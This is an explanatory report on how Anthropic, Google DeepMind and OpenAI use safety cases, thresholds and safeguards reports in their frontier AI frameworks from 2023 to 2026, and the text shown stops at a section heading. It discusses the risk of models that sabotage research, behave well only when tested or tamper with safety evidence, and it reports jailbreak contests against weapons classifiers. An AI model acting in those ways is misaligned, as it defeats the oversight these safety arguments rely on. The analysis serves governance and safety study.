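# Safety cases in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

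## What a safety case is and how the three frameworks work

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build some of the world's most capable AI models, and each has published a policy on how it decides whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. These policies, usually called frameworks, cover a few severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that now have such a policy.

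The frameworks are largely voluntary, and each company judges the models it builds, so what the company has to write down before it goes ahead matters a lot. Engineers in older industries use the term "safety case" for a document that argues a system is safe.

### The parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence's safety management standard, Defence Standard 00-56, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar definition, with "acceptably safe" as the standard, so a safety case for a nuclear plant or an oil platform does not have to show that it can never fail. The idea entered AI policy writing mainly in 2024, through *Safety Cases*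 by Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues and through *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). The second paper presents safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

The words about application and environment matter a great deal for AI because the same model can be released in different ways. A developer can offer a model through a service that it monitors, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download and alter. A safety argument that relies on monitoring does not hold for the published weights.

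A safety case has four parts: a top claim about the whole system, narrower sub-claims that are easier to check, evidence, and reasoning. The evidence may be test results, records of past use or expert judgement. The reasoning explains why the evidence supports the sub-claims and why the sub-claims together establish the top claim.

The claim "this model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon" can be tested only once "novice" and "serious help" are defined. Based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a novice could be someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and serious help could be help that would significantly advance that person's efforts to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The claim could then rest on two sub-claims.

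- *Novices with the model do no better than novices with an ordinary internet connection at the steps that usually defeat them.* The evidence could be a controlled trial in which both groups attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, along with experts' grades for the model's troubleshooting advice.
- *The tests drew out everything the model can do.* Here the evidence would be a record of the testers' efforts. They used a copy of the model trained not to refuse, gave it search tools, let it try each question many times, and found that extra effort no longer raised its scores.

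The argument is that if the testers measured the model at full strength and it made no difference to novices, then a novice elsewhere will get no serious help from it either. Both sub-claims are necessary, because a poor result in a half-hearted test is not evidence that the model is harmless.

The argument could still fail if the testers assumed that laboratory work is what stops novices, but the model actually helps with planning, which nobody tested. The top claim would then be false even though both sub-claims were true. The fault would be in the reasoning, which depends on an unstated assumption that the testers' list of steps was complete. A careful author would make that assumption a third sub-claim and look for evidence for it.

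Anthropic has done something like this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend, contains an argument made up of eight numbered claims. The seventh is that the company's threat modelling, its account of how harm could occur, is sufficient.

The same report also combines sub-claims in a different way. Its third claim is that unknown, severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, drawn from experience with earlier models, from training processes that researchers deliberately designed to go wrong, from the training of the models in question, and from direct assessment of them. Anthropic judges that each sub-claim makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them,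 and the strength of the combination depends on how independent they are. Four independent lines of evidence that each halve the odds of hidden misalignment cut those odds sixteenfold, but if all four rely on the same flawed test, together they may do little more than halve them.

### Three kinds of argument

Arguments that an AI model will not cause a given harm mostly come in three kinds.

An inability argument is that the model could not do the harm even if it tried or someone asked it to. The biological weapon example is one. Inability arguments are the simplest to make because they require no assumptions about the model's motives or the quality of anyone's defences, but they no longer hold once the model becomes capable enough to do the harm.

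A safeguards argument, often called a control argument, is that measures around the model will prevent harm even if the model is able to cause it. Measures against misuse could include a filter that blocks dangerous answers, along with security that keeps thieves from copying the weights. Measures against a misbehaving model could include monitoring and limits on what it can reach. The evidence comes mostly from people who attack the safeguards and report how far they got. A single new jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filters, can invalidate the argument.

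In a trust argument, the developer claims that the model will not do the harm, even though it could and would have the chance. Developers look for evidence in the model's behaviour across many situations and, increasingly, in its internal workings. This argument is the hardest of the three to support, because a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. Clymer and colleagues, who set out this classification, add a fourth kind of argument for the more distant future, in which people defer to AI advisers whose credibility they have established.

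Real safety arguments combine these kinds, and the mix changes as models improve. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The company expects that early versions can be fairly simple and rely heavily on what the models cannot do. Later versions will probably combine tests of ability with code review, internal monitoring, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic adds that by the time AI can automate research itself, models might be producing much of the analysis in the safety argument, so developers would have to consider whether a model had tampered with the evidence.

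### Why showing safety is harder than finding no danger

To argue that a model is safe, a developer has to do much more than report that it ran its tests and found nothing alarming.

Some of the gap is statistical. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail. If each attempt had a true success rate of *p*, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* is above about 1%. The result rules out only success rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. If people then made 10,000 real attempts, up to about 100 could succeed without contradicting the tests. This estimate assumes that real attempts resemble the testers' attempts, but a determined attacker will look for approaches that differ from theirs.

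The quality of the tests is a larger problem. Testers have to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, and if they do it badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that some of its tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. But a report that no danger was found would have looked the same whether or not the tests had missed one. Anyone arguing that a model was safe would have had to show that the tests were good enough to find the danger.

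The two standards differ most when evidence is missing. Missing evidence favours release if the developer only has to report danger, but counts against release if it has to show safety. Anthropic calls an argument that meets the heavier burden an affirmative case.

The heavier burden may be more than anyone can yet meet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. Making a full safety case for every model would also waste effort, since many models are plainly too weak to do severe harm. The frameworks therefore base their requirements on what a model can do.

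### Thresholds, tests, safeguards and a decision

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists identifying these thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, as its first core component. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The description of novices and weapons quoted above from Anthropic's policy is also a threshold.

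The companies then test whether a model has reached a threshold or is close to one. According to METR, the policies typically call for testing during training and both before and after deployment, with enough elicitation to bring out everything the model can do. Testing only before release would miss a good deal, because staff may use a powerful model internally for months before the public sees it, and users may find new ways to get more out of an old one.

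When a model reaches a threshold, the company has to put matching safeguards in place. If a model could help with known kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic applies a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous content, though trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also protects the model's weights against theft and pays outsiders to find ways past the classifiers.

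Someone then has to decide whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, is acceptable. Suppose a thousand people a year try to get a model's help with a weapon and the safeguards stop 99% of them. The residual risk comes from the other ten, and its size depends on how much harm they could do with the model's help. A very capable model with a good safeguard can therefore leave more residual risk than a weak model with none. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping risks "below acceptable levels", while OpenAI, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" them. Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold, so the decision depends heavily on the written argument and on whoever approves it.

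The decision can also be about how a model is developed. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, placed the model's training and testing under the strictest security rules, and left a significant number of research jobs paused until they could meet those rules (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

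The public usually sees a system card, the document on tests and safeguards that a developer releases with a model. Google also calls it a model card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on the model's training, its use inside the company, its abilities in each of the three tracked areas, and the safeguards. A system card can contain most of the evidence that a safety case would need and still leave out the argument. Anthropic similarly distinguishes system cards from its Risk Reports, which share much of their content but are meant to give an overall assessment of risk. The internal documents that inform the decision are often separate from both, and outsiders may see only a summary of them or nothing.

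### The versions, 2023 to 2026

All three companies revise their frameworks. OpenAI (2023) introduced its framework as a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the newest on a web page last updated on 2 December 2026. Google DeepMind's policy page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, listed version 3.1 as the latest in July 2026.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its April 2025 framework, though the GPT-6.2 system card of 17 November still uses its High and Critical levels. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

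| Framework | Version | Date | Main document required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | No named report; evaluation results |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Capability Report and Safeguards Report |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Capability Report and Safeguards Report |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Capability Report and Safeguards Report |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Risk Report |
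| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Risk Report |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Risk Report |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Risk Report |
| | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Response plan |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Safety case |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Safety case |
| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Safety case |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | 18 December 2023 | Scorecard |
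| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report |

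## Anthropic, 2023 to 2025: capability reports, safeguards reports and the affirmative case

Under the earliest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in force from 19 September 2023, Anthropic chose tests in advance and promised to act on the results, but the policy did not require a written safety argument. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous germs, and put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The company used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

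### Fixed tests and a sixfold margin

Version 1.0 included five sample tests for self-replication, and Anthropic thanked ARC Evals (now METR) for its help with this part of the policy. Each test was a task that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as inserting a hidden backdoor into an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the ASL-3 threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic was still developing the matching tests for biological weapons with outside experts.

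Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute so that its tests would give a warning before a model became dangerous. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would take to train an equally good model without any improvement in methods, so it rises with better algorithms as well as with more chips. If a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of *D*, tests with a sixfold margin trigger at *D*/6. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase, so a model that fell just short of triggering one round of tests would trigger the next at no more than 4*D*/6, or two-thirds of *D*.

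If a model triggered a test before the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and find out whether the danger was real. It could decide that the test was too cautious, but then it had to write new tests and add them to the policy before resuming training. The Board of Directors had to approve any change to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an external body, so staff could not easily replace a failed test with an easier one.

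The policy required little paperwork. Anthropic promised to share test results promptly with the Board and the trust, and with the public after release where possible. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, reported to the Board and the trust every quarter. The policy did not require a single document explaining why the results meant that a model was safe.

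In 2023, Anthropic expected that some future models would need more than tests to show they were safe. It wrote that the higher levels might require research breakthroughs to produce "affirmative evidence of a model's safety", which was "generally not possible today". It guessed that ASL-4, a level it had not yet defined, would require an "affirmative case" that a model would not, of its own accord, try to undermine the company's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. It thought this would take advances in the science of models' inner workings, training and testing, and that external audits would back up the case and the other ASL-4 measures. A year later, Anthropic used "affirmative case" for an argument about what a model is able to do, which is an easier question than what it would try to do.

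### Four lapses in the first year

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 2.0 and admitted four lapses in following the old one. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Its testers had replaced the sample tasks for self-replication without first updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring the update. Some tests had lacked the basic elicitation techniques mentioned earlier. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

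The missing margin was probably the most serious of the four lapses, because the whole scheme depended on it. If nobody knows how far below the danger point a test triggers, passing the test does not show that the model will still be safe at the next round. Anthropic said its techniques could not confidently predict the margin, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

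In version 2.0 Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin. It was partly relaxing rules it had broken, but it had a reasonable defence, at least on timing. It said that its teams had tested often to meet the three-month deadline when they should have been improving the tests, and that the three-day delay had allowed better elicitation.

### What the two reports had to contain

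In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the capability thresholds. It described the new processes as "inspired by safety case methodologies". Anthropic said it made the change because tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and because the most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve them beforehand.

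Anthropic set thresholds for two areas, AI research and development (AI R&D) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It set none for cyberattacks, but promised to keep investigating and to record important findings alongside its Capability Reports.

The process began with a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model met this standard if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. A model below the standard needed no more tests unless the RSO wanted them. For a model that met it, Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria to show that, barring a surprising advance, the model was unlikely to reach a threshold even if outsiders improved it with widely available techniques.

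- *Threat models.* The company had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential routes to harm, and that no route it had left untested carried substantial risk.
- *Tests.* It needed strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, along with an explanation of the results and a check that low scores did not come from faulty tests.
- *Elicitation.* Researchers with resources like those of a realistic attacker had to try to get useful help from the model and fail. They had to use a version without safety training, because an attacker might jailbreak the model or steal it.
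- *Forecasts.* The company had to estimate informally how much the results might improve before the next full round.

The Capability Report recorded these findings, made the affirmative case and recommended what to do about deployment. The threat-model criterion directly addresses the weakness in the earlier weapons example, an incomplete list of steps to test. The forecasts were a much weaker substitute for the old margin. Anthropic acknowledged that they were informal and that it would have to improve them before anyone could rely on them to judge risk.

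If Anthropic could not make the case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. It warned that there might be "a substantial period" when a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk.

A model treated this way needed ASL-3 safeguards. There were two standards, and Anthropic had to write a Safeguards Report for each one that applied. Each report described the measures, made an affirmative case that they met the standard, and again made a recommendation about deployment.

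The deployment standard required Anthropic to show that its measures made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. The report had to cover threat models, layered defences, red-teaming (testers' attacks on the safeguards), quick repair of any breach, monitoring, rules for trusted users, and models running on partners' systems. For monitoring, Anthropic had to state in advance what evidence would show that risk was within the accepted range.

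The security standard was about theft of the model's weights. For this standard, the report had to cover threat models, security controls, audits and partners' systems. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5% to 10% of its employees working on security or closely related tasks.

These requirements described results more than methods. In version 1.0, Anthropic expected world-class experts to spend at least many dozens of hours red-teaming each topic. In version 2.0, it set no number of hours. It also set no pass mark, because the right mark would depend on things like how quickly the company could fix a jailbreak. This let staff change their methods as they learned, but gave outsiders less to check.

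Anthropic also changed how it accounted for competitors when it assessed risk. In version 1.0, it measured risk against a world without other advanced AI systems, because it held that other companies' dangerous models did not make its own acceptable. In version 2.0, it still compared its models with the online resources of 2023 when it assessed weapons risk. But it added a footnote saying that if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic took this reasoning much further in its 2026 rewrite.

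### Who decided and who was only told

Both reports went through the same steps, which Anthropic kept in version 2.2.

| Step | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Unnamed Anthropic staff | Gathered evidence, made the case and recommended a decision |
| Internal critique | Teams familiar with the work | Gave feedback, usually to improve later reports |
| Outside input | Experts in the relevant fields | Advised on the assessments and gave feedback on the report |
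| Decision | CEO and RSO | Decided whether the case was good enough and whether to deploy |
| Notification | Board and LTBT | Received the decision, the report and any feedback before the company went ahead |

The CEO and the RSO made the final decision. Critics inside and outside the company could influence them, but the rules did not guarantee that they would hear criticism before they decided. Anthropic would generally collect feedback to refine its methods for the future, but on high-stakes issues the CEO and RSO would "likely" ask for it before deciding.

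The company had to tell the Board and the trust about a decision before acting on it, but the policy gave neither a vote on individual models. The Board could presumably still overrule the CEO through its ordinary authority over the company. It also kept the power to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the trust, but its approval now covered only the rules for making an argument and no longer the tests themselves.

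The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) had conflicting duties. The same person oversaw the policy, helped decide whether each argument met it, interpreted ambiguous passages, and received reports that the company had broken it. Anthropic partly addressed this by allowing complaints about the RSO's own conduct to go to members of the Board. It also promised to share summaries of the capability and safeguards reports with most staff, and nearly complete versions with a smaller group who might spot technical problems. It would publish summaries when it released a model.

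### The separate case on misalignment

A Capability Report argues that a model lacks a particular capability. Anthropic expected to need a different argument once models could do the work of its researchers, because those models would have the access and skill to sabotage that work.

In version 2.0, Anthropic first said that it expected to require "a strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals, "made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation". The threshold was a model that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic put off the details until models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

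In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, Anthropic turned the expectation into a commitment. It split the threshold in two, with AI R&D-4 as the level for automating an entry-level researcher. For a model at that level, Anthropic promised an affirmative case that would identify "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would describe, where relevant, evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment, mitigations such as monitoring, and the overall reasoning.

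This allows all three main kinds of safety argument, about inability, safeguards and trust. But Anthropic gave much less guidance here than it had for a Capability Report. It did not say what would make the evidence sufficient or set out a separate process for approving the case. It also dropped the wording about accountability.

Anthropic still said only that it expected to require an affirmative case for the higher level, AI R&D-5. This level covered dramatic acceleration, defined as two years' worth of progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that computing power for training had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, that better algorithms had added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training had added a factor of 3. The product of these is about 35 a year. Over two years that is 35², or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

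Version 2.1 also added a higher weapons threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. In the same update, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, saying that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into groups that match these levels. Instead, it would review the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

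Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, left the text on misalignment unchanged but narrowed the security standard. Anthropic had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the standard covered. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined to include any employee who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic called the revision minor, but a security report no longer had to show that a model was secure against the employees best placed to steal it.

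Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that weapons risk came mainly from many people getting access without safeguards, which a jailbreak was more likely to give them than a theft. It also argued that the main danger at the AI R&D-4 capability threshold was sabotage by the AI itself, which generally did not depend on stolen weights.

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 replaced these rules, Anthropic said its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, so the formal requirement did not apply to it. The company acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already begun writing reports on the risk of sabotage without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

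In November 2024, Anthropic researchers published three sketches of parts of a possible safety case for ASL-4 models. The sketches did not commit the company to anything. One relied on examining a model's inner workings, one on monitoring and restricting the model, and one on analysing which behaviour its training would reward.

### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold Anthropic could not rule out

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic deployed under ASL-3. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, concerned serious help to novices with CBRN weapons. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the biological tests included trials of whether the model helped people with the steps to acquire a weapon, red-teaming by experts, long virology tasks, and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders.

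Anthropic explained its decision in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold but showed some improvement on biological tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next frontier model even if it had not established that the model needed them. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried.

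Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but did not conclude that it had. It said that such judgements take longer as models get closer to the threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need ASL-4 protections, which the policy required it to establish before release. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, had improved less and did not approach the threshold.

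Anthropic presented the decision as a precaution and said that it might remove the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. But the company had little choice under its own rules, which required the stronger safeguards for any model that it could not show to be far enough below a threshold. This burden of proof affected the decision, because the unsettled evidence counted against releasing the model with ordinary safeguards.

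### The published argument for the safeguards

Anthropic could no longer rely on the model's limited capabilities, so it had to argue that its safeguards would work. The argument about misuse is in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of the internal document.

Anthropic first interpreted "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" as requiring it to find the most likely ways that AI could help people get CBRN weapons and put significant obstacles in their way. It rejected stricter readings, such as guarding against every possible route or stopping every attempt, as disproportionate. It also declined to set a numerical target because there are no solid statistics on how often AI leads to such harm. That reason is fair, but Anthropic still wrote the standard, chose how to interpret it and judged whether it had passed.

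The argument depends on the assumption that a novice attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic reached this conclusion after consulting outside specialists, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Getting that many answers would require a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on most questions in the field and still produces detailed, accurate answers. Anthropic therefore set out to make these jailbreaks hard to find and quick to fix. Classifiers screen conversations in real time, and slower, more powerful ones check for anything they missed. The company also paid up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for them.

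The main evidence came from a public contest in which people tried to bypass the classifiers and get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

This shows that the method can work, but the contest tested an earlier system. Anthropic pointed out that the classifiers in its product were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat. The subject also differed, since the classifiers protecting Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic tested the release version separately by applying jailbreak techniques it already knew about to 25 biology questions, and blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples.

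Anthropic also argued that a successful jailbreak often makes a model less useful. Graders scored the contest answers for detail and compared them with answers from an unguarded model. The company wrote that the unguarded model's scores were "consistently much higher". They were higher on seven of the eight questions, but on the other, the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 and the unguarded ones 4.4. Contestants also moved on as soon as an answer passed, so their scores do not show how much detail they could have obtained with more effort.

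Anthropic got more direct evidence from a small trial, in which it asked 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another also had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with an expert's jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical problems, which should have helped it. But eight people per group were too few to reliably detect a moderate benefit, and Anthropic cautioned that the result might not hold for other jailbreaks.

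As evidence that it could fix weaknesses quickly, the company showed that it could generate variations on known attacks and train a new classifier on them. In a test on later attacks from the same red-teaming data, the new classifier cut the success rate from 11% to 0.53%. Building it took under an hour and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%.

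Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. Whether this is reassuring depends on the attacker. Someone who needs steady help for months would keep losing access, while someone who needs a single afternoon could wait for a day when a jailbreak was available. Anthropic said it could not be confident about how likely the second kind of attacker was. It left such cases out of its main analysis, though it believed its safeguards reduced that risk as well.

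The company also considered attackers who find or buy a private jailbreak, abuse a trusted user's exemption, steal the weights, use a stolen copy that someone else has made widely available, or piece together help from harmless-looking questions. It judged all of these unlikely. Its judgement about stolen copies relied on the security standard, which it had narrowed eight days before the release. The standard no longer covered the threat from employees with access to the weights, and a single copy published online could reach many people.

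The list of developments that would undermine the argument is one of the document's stronger parts. It includes new evidence that novices need less help than Anthropic thought, and a black market where universal jailbreaks sell for more than the company pays for them. If such a development seriously weakened the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic also promised to reassess the whole argument at least once a year.

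### Who approved the release

Neither the redacted report nor the announcement names who approved it. Under version 2.2, the decision belonged to the CEO, Dario Amodei, and the RSO, Jared Kaplan, both co-founders. Before release, they had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the Board and the trust. The published report includes no internal critique or outside assessment of the argument as a whole, and does not record when the Board and the trust received it. Anthropic had promised to have outsiders review about once a year whether it followed its main procedures, but that review would not cover whether its safety arguments were sound.

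## Anthropic, 2026: Risk Reports and the demand for a strong argument

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped both the affirmative case on capabilities and the promised one on misalignment. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also recommends that developers of the most capable models "make a strong argument" that certain catastrophes will not happen, but it commits to making that argument itself only in narrow circumstances.

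### Why Anthropic gave up the old rules

The thresholds proved much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, although the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the work ended. The company could still add safeguards as a precaution, as it had with Claude Opus 4. But it had also hoped to persuade governments and competitors to act by showing that models had crossed the thresholds, and its uncertainty made that evidence weak.

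Governments had been slow to act. Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had not yet gained much support at the US federal level.

The safeguards for higher thresholds also looked out of reach for a single company. Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. The report describes its Security Level 5, which aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

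The general argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is about collective action. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but it thought the problem likely and changed its rules in anticipation.

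Williams and Freund mention a further reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

The core of the new policy is a three-column table. The left column lists four thresholds. The middle column summarises what Anthropic plans to do at each one regardless of what its competitors do, and the right column sets out what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. In the table, the strong argument appears only in the right column. Anthropic calls the recommendations in that column its "north star" but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

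| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Strong argument recommended for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models that significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | The same, even for well-resourced groups |
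| Models with enough access and ability to carry out damaging sabotage | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk in Risk Reports | The models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Models that automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, expert research teams | Security research, logging, alignment tests, better red-teaming and Risk Reports | Neither users, insiders nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

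Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. The gap between its plan and the recommendation is widest for automated research.

That threshold covers research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for automation of AI research, which is easier to measure and could quickly lead to all the other dangers. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research.

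Doubling means two years of progress in one, as in the old AI R&D-5 threshold. Anthropic compares the actual pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- finish ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
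- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their inner workings;
- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined;
- publish the state of this work in Risk Reports, subject to external review.

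Anthropic recommends that the industry make a strong argument for three claims. The first is that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about RAND's Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. The second is that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the CEO, get no significant help. The third is that the models have not acquired dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

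Anthropic's plan mostly lists work to do, while the recommendation is about whether that work succeeds. The company could finish every project and still be unable to argue that a hostile state could not steal its models. The claim about insiders is also far more demanding than the ASL-3 security standard, from which Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders in 2025.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains the detailed goals. It will grade these goals in public, but they are not "hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on finding jailbreaks almost three months early, on 6 October 2026. It had compared its own automated system with bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. A published target with a date is easier to check than a general promise to improve, but Anthropic set the goal, chose the comparison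 and graded the result.

### When the strong argument binds Anthropic

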